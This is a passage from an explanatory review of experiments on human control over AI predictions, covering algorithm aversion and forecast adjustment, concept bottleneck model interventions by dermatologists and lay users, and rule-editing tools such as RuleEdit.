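All 12 participants preferred SMILY, but Cai and colleagues found no reliable effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses (p = 0.55) or on their confidence. With 36 assessments per version, the study could have missed a modest improvement. The researchers had also chosen images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, so it is harder to say which diagnoses were correct.

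The higher trust may have been justified, since SMILY found more relevant images. But a pathologist could also use the sliders to find support for a diagnosis they already favour, by moving them until the results look right. Some participants used the sliders in a more balanced way, looking through images ranging from separate to fused glands to see where their case belonged. Since SMILY doesn't offer a diagnosis, the experiment couldn't measure whether people with more control are better at telling right advice from wrong.

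## Experiments that let people adjust the prediction or supply its inputs

The best-known evidence for giving people control over predictions comes from research on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) started from their earlier finding that most people would use an algorithm's forecasts if they knew nothing about its record. Once people had seen it make mistakes, many preferred a person's forecasts, even if they had also seen the person make bigger mistakes. One explanation is that people expect algorithms to err but believe humans can be perfect. In that case, people might accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could step in when they thought it was wrong.

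Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Some could change the model's forecasts within limits if they chose to use the model.

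| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose it, laboratory study | Chose it, online study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

The laboratory study had 288 participants, with an average age of 22. One group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked, without making a choice first. The online study had 816 participants.

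Almost as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10, though a change of 2 can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5. People also changed the forecasts by much less than they were allowed to, an average of 1.3 percentiles when the limit was 2 and 5.0 when it was 10. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the power to fix it. The preference also extended to other people's forecasts. In a further study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing a model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

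### A replication, and a choice made only once

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a new task and a preregistered plan in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. Of the participants who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them.

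Half the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's prediction. The graphs made little difference to whether people chose the model, which 63.9% did with the graphs and 60.2% did without them. The graphs described the model in general, and people saw them before knowing they would have to choose, so many may not have studied them. An explanation of each prediction might have worked better. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit for accuracy, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect as small as the one they observed.

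In both sets of experiments, people decided only once whether to use the model, before making any predictions. Those who couldn't change anything had to use it for the whole series or not at all. An accept-or-reject interface is less rigid, because a doctor who rejects one prediction can still accept the next.

One of the laboratory conditions was close to an accept-or-reject interface. People in it could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own, which let them reject half its advice. Of these people, 73% chose to use the model, about the same as the 76% who chose it when they could adjust every forecast slightly. The experiments therefore show that people prefer some control to none, but not that they prefer adjusting predictions to rejecting them one at a time.

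### Whether the adjustments were any good

People who are more willing to use a model may be no better at telling when it is wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, with 818 online participants, tested this most directly. For the first ten forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who could make adjustments were more satisfied. However, those who could adjust freely made reliably larger errors than those who used the model's forecasts unchanged. Those limited to 10 percentiles made slightly larger errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

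Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows is again small enough to be chance. For comparison, suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve and someone moves every forecast by 5 percentiles, about the average change in the limited group. If they always move the forecast in the right direction, the average error falls by about 4 points. If they choose the direction at random, it rises by about half a point, which is much closer to the actual results.

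The right to adjust can still be worth granting, because it persuades people to give up their own, worse forecasts. Let s₀ be the share of people who choose the model when they can't adjust it and s₁ the share who choose it when they can. Let m be the model's average error, h the average error of people working alone, and d the error that adjustments add. Allowing adjustments reduces the average error of the whole group if

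d < (s₁ − s₀) × (h − m) / s₁

With the laboratory shares of 32% and 76% and the errors in the table, adjustments could add up to 3.6 points of error before cancelling the benefit, and free adjustment added about 2. The calculation is rough because it combines two studies and people chose their own method in the second round. But it supports Dietvorst and colleagues' conclusion that organisations may have to tolerate some harmful adjustments to get people to use a better forecast.

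The argument depends on the model being better than the expert, as it was in Küper and colleagues' experiment with dermatologists. If the expert is better (h is smaller than m), persuading more experts to use the model makes the average decision worse unless their adjustments offset the loss.

Bohlen and colleagues are more optimistic about people's adjustments. They found that 68 of 280 participants predicted rentals more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. They suggest that seeing the predictions helped these people find and correct the model's mistakes.

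Luck could explain most of the cases in which people beat the model. At most about 41% of the 165 people who could both see and adjust the predictions did so, and someone who moved every prediction slightly up or down at random would beat the model over 20 predictions nearly half the time. The 100 people who saw every prediction and could change it freely were also less accurate than the model on average, with an error of 100 bikes against about 80 for the model alone. They did better than people who could only use the model unchanged or not use it at all, whose average error was 128, but mainly because everyone in the free group saw the predictions.

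### When the person knows something the model doesn't

Participants in these experiments had the same facts as the model and no special knowledge of the task, so they had little basis for improving its forecasts. An expert may know relevant facts that aren't among the model's inputs. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a model predicts who will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can safely overrule the prediction for that person, however accurate the model usually is.

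Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reviews field studies suggesting that professionals do have such knowledge. Managers at a British healthcare company were good at choosing inaccurate sales forecasts to revise, and their changes improved accuracy overall, though the managers tended to be too optimistic. Large changes helped more often than small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward changes also improved accuracy, while upward changes, especially small ones, reduced it on average.

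A limit of 10 percentiles on adjustments prevents the wild changes that lay people make, but it also prevents an expert from correcting a forecast that is wrong by 40. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks, and say that research with professional forecasters would be especially useful. A company could instead allow large changes but ask for a reason. Feddersen cites a study in which asking people to give reasons, or to request a change explicitly, reduced harmful adjustments without reducing useful ones.

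Giving people more ways to adjust a forecast doesn't necessarily help. In Feddersen's own experiment, about 230 online workers who had or wanted jobs in management or sales reviewed two-week sales forecasts for three food products. All could drag individual values up or down. One group also saw each forecast's components, such as the general level of sales and the weekly pattern, and another could edit those components directly.

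| | Forecast only | Parts shown | Parts editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that people changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Final error relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who could edit the parts of a forecast left more forecasts unchanged, but the changes they did make were the largest and most varied of the three groups. Redrawing a weekly pattern alters many days at once, so a small mistake can make the forecast much less accurate. This group was also the least satisfied and reported understanding the model least. Average errors did not differ reliably between groups, and in all three they were larger than the model's own.

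Feddersen calls the design a worst case. Participants had no outside information, and the bonus rewarded improvements without penalising mistakes, which encouraged them to gamble. Even so, their changes clearly improved the forecast for one product, where the model's prediction was visibly too low. Across the products, changes helped on average only where the model did worse than a simple statistical method. Lay people may therefore be able to correct an obvious mistake in a forecast, even if most of their other changes do harm.

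### Control over how the model is built

People can also influence a model before it makes any predictions. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) distinguish outcome control (modifying or appealing a prediction) from process control (influencing how developers build the model). They repeated, with online workers, an earlier experiment on outcome control and added conditions in which people chose the training algorithm or the factors the model would use.

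Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the factors did not. Combining outcome control with process control worked no better than either alone. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 account of the same research, reports that the repeated experiment only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and that results from online workers can be hard to reproduce. Bohlen and colleagues clearly replicated the benefit, so it is probably real, but its size may depend on the task and the participants.

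People don't learn which predictions will be wrong by choosing a model's training algorithm. If the choice makes them more willing to use the model, it is probably because they had some influence over it, as with the 2-percentile limit. It is harder to interpret why letting people change the factors failed. Deciding whether a model should consider age at all is a different task from correcting one patient's age, so the result is weak evidence about experts who correct the data for a particular case.

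### Describing the case to the AI

Gomez and colleagues studied people who supplied information about each case before the AI gave its answer. The 28 participants, mostly current or former graduate students, judged an AI's identifications of 24 birds. They knew little about birds, naming fewer than one in five correctly on a test beforehand.

For eight of the photographs, participants just asked for the AI's answer. For another eight, they first used menus to describe at least three features of the bird, such as its wing colour. For the remaining eight, the AI also suggested which features to describe. Participants then said whether they agreed with the AI's answer, and the researchers counted "not sure" as disagreement. The AI was right about five of the eight birds in each set.

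| | Asked for the answer | Described the bird | Described it with the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 76 of 224 (34%) | 112 of 224 (50%) | 108 of 224 (48%) |
| Accepted a right answer | about 45 of 140 (32%) | 71 of 140 (51%) | 66 of 140 (47%) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | about 31 of 84 (37%) | 41 of 84 (49%) | 42 of 84 (50%) |

The two approximate figures are estimates based on the study's odds ratios and the total of 76.

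Describing the bird reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, which Gomez and colleagues call undertrust and overtrust. The fall in under-reliance was statistically significant in both versions. The rise in over-reliance was significant when the AI suggested features (p = 0.038) and just short of significance when it didn't (p = 0.056). People accepted more of the AI's answers overall, but they weren't noticeably more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones in either version.

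The descriptions had no effect on the AI's answers, which the researchers had fixed in advance to keep its accuracy the same throughout. An animation made it look as if the AI was processing each new feature. Participants still felt more like they were working in a team. Their average rating was 2.4 out of 5 when they only asked for an answer, 3.2 when they described the bird and 3.7 when the AI made suggestions. Three quarters preferred the version with suggestions. Participants decided faster after describing the bird, taking under six seconds on average instead of seven and a half.

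Feeling involved was therefore enough to make people agree more often. In a real product, the descriptions would affect the answer, and good ones might make the AI more accurate. This experiment can't show whether that benefit would outweigh the extra over-reliance. Participants also had unusually little information to judge the AI by, and they received no feedback. They answered "not sure" 371 times out of 672 and "no" only five times, so most of the under-reliance reflected uncertainty rather than firm rejection of the AI's answer.

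Experts would be better able than novices to judge both the description and the answer, but both groups would face the same risk. If a dermatologist mistakenly enters "irregular border" and the AI relies on that description, its answer repeats her mistake. She may then take its agreement as independent support for her diagnosis, even though the answer is based on her own description. Changing a concept that the model detected carries a similar risk, but she at least starts with a second reading of the image.

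### Repairing the output by hand

People behave rather differently when they can see an AI's mistakes. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people making interactive maps, 12 of them professional data journalists. The mapping program, cartokit, writes the code for a map as the user changes it with menus and sliders. The researchers added GPT-5, a language model that could change the same settings in response to typed requests. Users could see what it had changed, undo it or correct it by hand.

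When the model got a request partly right, several participants kept the useful changes and fixed the rest themselves. One asked it to make a map layer of 2020 election results look like the 2024 layer. The result was close, but the participant saw that it didn't quite match and corrected three settings the model had missed. With an accept-or-reject interface, the participant would have had to keep the flawed layer or start again.

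People rarely used the language model, even though they could correct it. Of the 2,946 changes they made when they had both the model and the menus and sliders, 181, or 6%, came from the model. Ten people stopped using it after early failures, some after just one. One participant described seeing an error message on the first attempt and deciding, "Ok, not using that." Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the menus and sliders made it easier to give up on the model, because they gave people another quick way to make changes.

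This seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments, in which control made people more willing to use a model. The results may differ because participants who turned down the forecasting model had to rely on their own, less accurate guesses, whereas the mapmakers could do the work quickly and reliably by hand. All 18 mapmakers reproduced a published map using the menus and sliders alone, in a median time of 5 minutes 17 seconds. All 18 also succeeded with the language model available, in a median of 7 minutes 11 seconds, though the difference in time could be due to chance. With only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used GPT-5, nine of the 18 finished within the half-hour limit.

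Using the model for few changes may therefore have been sensible. It also isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the model did not outperform people working by hand. Giving up after one failure is harder to justify for repetitive work, such as copying a long series of settings to another layer, where several participants found the model useful. A newer model would probably fail less often, but people who had given up on the earlier one wouldn't find that out.

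The 6% figure measures how often people used the model, not how well they judged its work. Ziegler and colleagues didn't count how many of its correct changes people undid or how many of its mistakes they left in place. Their observations suggest that some mistakes were easy to catch because the menus showed which settings had changed. Participants often couldn't tell everything the model had changed from the map alone. One participant who had asked for data grouped in steps of 0.25 saw from a menu that the model had switched to equal intervals, and realised it had only partly followed the request.

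## Experiments that let people correct the concepts behind a prediction

Concept bottleneck models let users fix a prediction by correcting the individual features behind it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this design from older image-recognition systems and showed that it could be about as accurate as an ordinary neural network.

### How a correction changes the prediction

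The model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and estimates a list of concepts c. The second, f, takes only those concepts and produces the prediction y:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The concepts are a bottleneck because f, the function that makes the prediction, receives no other information from the photograph. When a user changes a concept, the model replaces its own value with the user's and runs f again.

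Suppose a model for moles uses three concepts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: an irregular border (c₁), several colours (c₂), and a waxy, stuck-on surface (c₃), which suggests a harmless growth. With invented weights, f might compute

score = −1 + 2c₁ + 1.5c₂ − 2c₃

and convert the score into a probability of malignancy, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

| Concepts marked as present | Score | Probability of malignancy |
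|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, several colours | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Several colours | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Several colours, waxy surface | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Here the dermatologist can remove the finding she disagreed with, the irregular border, without rejecting the diagnosis. The probability of malignancy falls from 0.92 to 0.62, so the model still classes the mole as malignant. If she then adds a waxy surface that the model missed, the probability falls to 0.18 and the diagnosis changes. She still can't record that the mole has doubled in size, because growth isn't on the list of concepts.

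She could also have overridden the diagnosis directly. Koh and colleagues expect corrections to be most useful when people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer, as when someone can see that a bird's wing is black but doesn't know the species. A specialist who can diagnose the mole herself gains less from this. For her, the main benefit is that the model uses her correction in its prediction, and she can see how much the prediction changes.

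### Corrections by a computer that knows the truth

Koh and colleagues tested the idea without human users. In one task, a model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the correct ones from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Corrections also helped the model identify bird species, though Koh and colleagues call that result optimistic because it assumes experts never misidentify a feature.

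The benefit depended on how the researchers trained the model. They could train f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, on the true concepts, or train it together with g, which predicts the concepts. Training them together let g distort the concept values if that improved the final prediction. Models whose f had learned from true concepts were the most accurate after the computer corrected all ten concepts, but slightly less accurate before any corrections. One jointly trained model, whose training put much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts, became slightly less accurate when the computer corrected its concepts.

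Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, give this property a name, intervenability, and a definition. It is the average fall in the model's prediction loss after someone edits the concepts:

intervenability = average of [ L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

Here ĉ is the list of concepts the model detected, c′ is the edited list, y is now the right answer, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the right answer. A common choice for L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a biopsy shows that the mole is harmless. Marking the waxy surface then reduces the loss from 0.97 to 0.20, an improvement of 0.77. If the biopsy shows cancer, the same change increases the loss from 0.47 to 1.70, even though the mole does have a waxy surface. A true correction can therefore make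 an individual prediction worse, and intervenability measures whether corrections help on average.

A model's intervenability also depends on who does the editing. Laguna and colleagues used simulated edits, but they point out that the formula could use a person's edits instead. A model could then be highly intervenable for a specialist and not at all for a novice.

The researchers also found a way to correct concepts in an ordinary neural network, which has no bottleneck. They train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the concepts from the network's internal activity. When a user changes a concept, the system looks for a small change to that activity that brings the probe's output in line with the user's value, then runs the rest of the network to get a new prediction. On chest X-rays, correcting concepts improved predictions more in networks fine-tuned for this purpose than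 in concept bottleneck models.

Medical researchers still often simulate clinicians' corrections. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong concepts with correct ones made a model better at separating diseased from healthy cases. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses. The method has yet to be tested with radiologists.

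*NeRD* (2026) reports an experiment on skin lesions in which corrections raised diagnostic accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. The researchers corrected only cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. The corrections therefore couldn't spoil a right diagnosis, but a clinician wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. Even with this favorable selection, the corrections fixed only about a quarter of the model's wrong diagnoses.

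### Corrections by someone who makes mistakes

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) simulated a less perfect expert. Its models sorted pictures of invented robots into two types, using concepts such as head shape and whether the robot had knees. Because the researchers had created the robots, they knew every concept and the exact rule linking concepts to types. The table shows how often a standard concept bottleneck model was right, depending on who corrected it and how many concepts they could correct per robot.

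| Who made the corrections | None | Up to one | Up to three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer that knew the truth | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| A simulated expert, right about each concept 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

An ordinary neural network got 88% right on the same task without any corrections. The simulated expert barely beat it with one correction per robot and did worse with more. This is probably because the expert was right 80% of the time, so its corrections helped with knees, which the model detected no better than chance, but added mistakes on concepts the model detected well.

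The language model answered about as many concept questions correctly as the simulated expert. But like the bottleneck model, it did no better than chance on questions about knees, so it could offer little help where the bottleneck model needed it. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the benefits of correction switched between them too. This suggests that a display for clinicians should point out the concepts the bottleneck model detects badly, and leave the others alone unless something looks wrong.

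People can't use corrections to add a concept that is missing from the list. In another version of the task, the list covered only the foot shapes in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. Even when every listed concept was correct, the model's predictions were correct for 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

Even true corrections can reduce accuracy. When an image-recognition program had labelled the training concepts automatically, replacing all the model's concept values with the true ones reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues trace this to leakage. A detector produces a number such as 0.7 or 0.9, and f can learn to use small differences between these numbers as clues about the rest of the picture. A correction replaces the number with a 1 or a 0, which removes the clue. To check this explanation, they replaced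 the numbers with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This did not change which concepts the model marked as present, but it reduced accuracy by a similar amount. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

Developers can reduce leakage, the information that bypasses the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that with less leakage, correct changes to the concepts improve predictions more, but mistaken changes also damage them more.

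Experts may also be unsure. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work assumed people were always certain and correct, and proposes letting users enter a probability. A dermatologist who thinks there is a 50% chance that the mole has a waxy surface could set c₃ to 0.5, which gives a malignancy probability of 0.38 instead of 0.18 or 0.62. In the paper's simulations, corrections became much less useful as uncertainty grew. Training the model on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training made it worse.

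A yes-or-no box is particularly risky when the user can't see the feature. Researchers working with bird photographs commonly recorded hidden features as absent, so a black-winged bird whose wings were out of view counted as not having black wings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested this practice on pictures where the model had already detected every concept correctly. Applying these corrections increased the model's errors more than sevenfold. An interface for experts therefore needs a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's estimate in place.

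### Dermatologists who could move the sliders

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with people. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed its diagnosis and a list of detected concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the diagnosis update. Half of them also saw heat maps of the image areas behind each concept. The model was right about 70% of the images.

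Seven of the twelve participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, on what works out to 32 of the 120 images, and two of them made almost 60 of those changes.

| | With slider changes | Without slider changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model's first diagnosis (by image) | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 72 of 88 (81.8%) |
| Correct final diagnoses (by participant) | 55 of 70 (78.6%) | 39 of 50 (78.0%) |

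The counts follow from the published percentages. The first row compares images on which someone moved a slider with all other images, while the second compares the seven people who used the sliders at least once with the five who never did.

Furby and colleagues argue that the sliders helped people calibrate their trust, because an agreement rate of 65.6% is closer than 81.8% to the model's accuracy of 70%. This is weak evidence, since an agreement rate can match a model's accuracy even if people agree in the wrong cases. The model may also have been less accurate on those 32 images than on the full set, in which case 65.6% agreement might be too high.

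The doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they probably did so when the model's diagnosis looked wrong. Their doubt would then explain both the slider changes and the lower agreement. This explanation is more plausible because the comparison uses the model's first diagnosis, from before anyone moved a slider. Every doctor in this study had the sliders, so researchers would have to run a study that gives them to only some doctors to find out whether they change reliance.

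Across all 120 images, the published totals imply that the doctors agreed with about 75 of the model's 84 correct diagnoses and about 18 of its 36 wrong ones, assuming there were only two possible answers. They could clearly tell good advice from bad, but they still agreed with half of the wrong diagnoses. Furby and colleagues don't report these figures separately for images with and without slider changes, and the doctors would have reached some of the same diagnoses without the AI.

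### Better concepts without better diagnoses

The doctors' changes generally made the list of concepts more accurate, but mostly didn't make the model's own diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. As in the worked example, removing one wrong finding may leave the others strong enough to support the same diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave the concepts different weights than the doctors did. A doctor might correct the concept she considers most important and find that the correction hardly changes the model's score. Leakage is another possible explanation, though the study didn't test for it.

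Some of the changes were also not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of the changes as error corrections and 45 as adjustments, in which a participant tried intermediate values or changed the same concept repeatedly. A doctor who moves a slider to see what happens is testing the model, and she may not believe the resulting diagnosis. Researchers could separate the two by giving users one button to try a change and another to confirm it.

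The same team ran a larger experiment with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack each. A model recommended moves based on the cards, using concepts such as the total value of the player's hand. Half the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate in tests, and the other half had one that was 81.3% accurate. Within each half, some saw only the recommendation, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

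Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves for which they had changed a concept and 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections increase trust. But the 86.7% includes agreement with any recommendation the model made during a move, before or after a change, so players who changed concepts had more chances to agree. On those moves, they agreed with the first recommendation 76.7% of the time, almost the same as for the other moves, and with the last 83.3% of the time.

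Players may also have changed the recommendations to match what they already wanted to do, instead of being persuaded by them. For example, a player who wants to take another card can change the concepts until the model recommends it.

Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Those who changed concepts did not do reliably better than those who didn't. Any benefit seemed limited to the less accurate model, which had more mistakes to correct. Furby and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people could choose the part of an image that a model should focus on. These participants labelled 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

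### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

The blackjack groups had only 13 people each, and none of the dermatologists worked without AI or with only its diagnosis. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, with all the necessary comparison groups, on 705 lay people from the UK. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

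Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. One group had no AI support, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third saw the answer with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. A fourth group could also click on a concept to switch it on or off, which updated the model's answer. Nobody learned whether their own answers were right.

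| Average accuracy | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and read-only concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts users could change | 83% | 83% |

Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%. In both experiments, people who could change the concepts did better than people without support. They did not do reliably better than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.637 for the birds) or people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them.

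The concepts seem to have helped in different ways in the two tasks. With emails, when the model was wrong, people who saw read-only concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in these cases matched the model's answer, and over-reliance was 32% with the concepts and 45% without them. With birds, the largest benefit came when the model was right. People classified 74% of these birds correctly without support, 85% when they saw the model's answer, and about 90% when they also saw the concepts.

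When the model misidentified a bird, people who could change the concepts still gave the wrong answer 40% of the time. The rounded averages imply that people without any AI were wrong about roughly 26% to 35% of these birds, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

### The third who never changed a concept

Of the people who could change concepts, 31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the bird experiment never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded those 30 people from the bird experiment, the group's average accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The difference between 86% and the 79% for people who saw only the answer was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

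This comparison isn't fair, because the people who clicked may already have been more careful. The averages imply that the 30 who never clicked were right about 77% of the time. They had the same information as the people with read-only concepts, who averaged 82%, so they were probably paying less attention. If the read-only group included the same proportion of inattentive people with the same low scores, the rest of that group averaged close to 85%, which would eliminate nearly all of the advantage from being able to change the concepts.

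Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since excluding people in the email experiment did not produce a comparable improvement. Their detailed figures weaken this argument. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer, relative to no support, from 1.98 to 2.69 in the bird experiment and from 1.65 to 2.04 in the email experiment, an increase more than half as large.

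The results for individual birds are better evidence of a benefit. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. People may have changed concepts more often for birds whose features were easy to see, but it is reasonable to think that corrections helped with birds and not with emails.

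The rates at which people changed concepts suggest why. With birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Let w be the share of concepts the model gets wrong, a the share of wrong concepts that people change, and b the share of right ones that they change. Their changes make the list more accurate only if

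w × a > (1 − w) × b

People's changes improve the list of concepts only if the model is wrong about more than 13% of the concepts for birds, or more than 29% for emails. In tests against the datasets' own labels, its detectors were wrong about 38% of the bird concepts and 10% of the email concepts, so people's changes would improve the list for birds and make it worse for emails.

This is only a rough explanation. The researchers specially selected the items for the experiments, so the detectors' error rates may have been different on them, and people sometimes clicked just to see what would happen. Many of the mistakes about emails were probably matters of opinion. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they agreed 90% of the time for birds and 74% for emails. A user who changes "operational tone" may define it differently from how the model learned it, and the model can't benefit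 from such a correction.

The same difficulty could arise in medicine. Two specialists may agree that a mole looks worrying but disagree about whether its border counts as irregular. Before asking clinicians to correct a concept, developers could measure how often clinicians agree about it and compare that rate with the model's accuracy.

Even with clear concepts, people also left two thirds of the wrongly detected bird features uncorrected, although the researchers had chosen photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. There were only six concepts and ten birds, so checking them all would have taken little time. Clinicians with a longer list to check and patients waiting may correct fewer mistakes.

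Another weakness of the bird experiment is that Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and excluded a far larger share of the group without support than of the others. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was. After the first 400 participants, the researchers also stopped assigning people to groups completely at random, because they needed to refill the groups that had lost the most people. The results were similar when they analyzed only those first 400.

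### Trust, and wrong concepts beside right answers

Being able to change concepts did not make participants trust the model more. In both experiments, average scores on an eight-question trust scale did not differ reliably between the groups that had AI support. On one question, whether the system could do the task better than a novice, people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings than people who saw only the model's answer. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails and 4 instead of 5 for birds.

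This difference appeared only after the researchers excluded people who never clicked, so it has the same self-selection problem. If using the concepts did cause the difference, it made people's beliefs less accurate on this point. The model was right about 80% of the items, while novices without support scored 73% to 76%. Participants had no feedback showing this, but they could see some of the model's mistakes about concepts and may have concluded that its answers were worse than they were.

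Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in people's behaviour with an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment. They tested whether people were less likely to agree with the model's correct species identifications when it had some of the concepts wrong. Among people who could only read the concepts, each additional mistake multiplied the odds of agreeing with the right answer by 0.72. If 90% of people would agree when the model made no mistakes in the concepts, about 87% would agree after one mistake and 82% after two.

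On its own, the estimate is too uncertain to show that mistakes had any effect (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.59), and no case had more than two mistakes. Among people who could change the concepts, the estimate was 1.21, also indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), which is modest support for the idea that corrections keep a faulty finding from making people doubt a correct answer.

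The instructions could plausibly explain such a difference. They told people who could change the concepts that they might agree with the model's answer but not with its features, and asked them to correct the features in that case. These people could therefore treat "striped chest" as a mistake and still accept "Savannah sparrow". People with read-only concepts had no way to record that distinction, though they could still make it in their heads. Since a third of the people who could change the concepts never did, the instructions may have mattered as much as actually making changes.

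## Editing the rules or the written reasoning behind a prediction

A dermatologist who corrects a concept doesn't change how much weight the model gives it. If she thinks irregular borders count for too much in general, she needs to edit the model's rules. Some tools now allow this, and others let people rewrite a language model's chain of thought.

### Warnings when simple rules contradict the model

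Lee and Teo's *RuleEdit* (2026) describes a tool for judging how well people move after a stroke. The user watches a video of a patient raising a hand to the mouth and gives the movement one of three scores. The scores cover how far the hand gets and whether the patient compensates, for instance by leaning the trunk. A neural network proposes a score based on the positions of the patient's joints. The tool also has a few simple rules, each of which turns a single measurement, such as the distance between wrist and head, into a score by comparing it with two thresholds.

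The user first watches the video and records a score. The tool then shows the network's score, its confidence and the three measurements that most influenced the score. If the rules give a different score, the tool displays a warning with the conflicting evidence. The user accepts or overrides the network's score. Later, the user can correct the label or edit a rule by moving its thresholds. The user can preview the effect before deciding whether to keep the edit.

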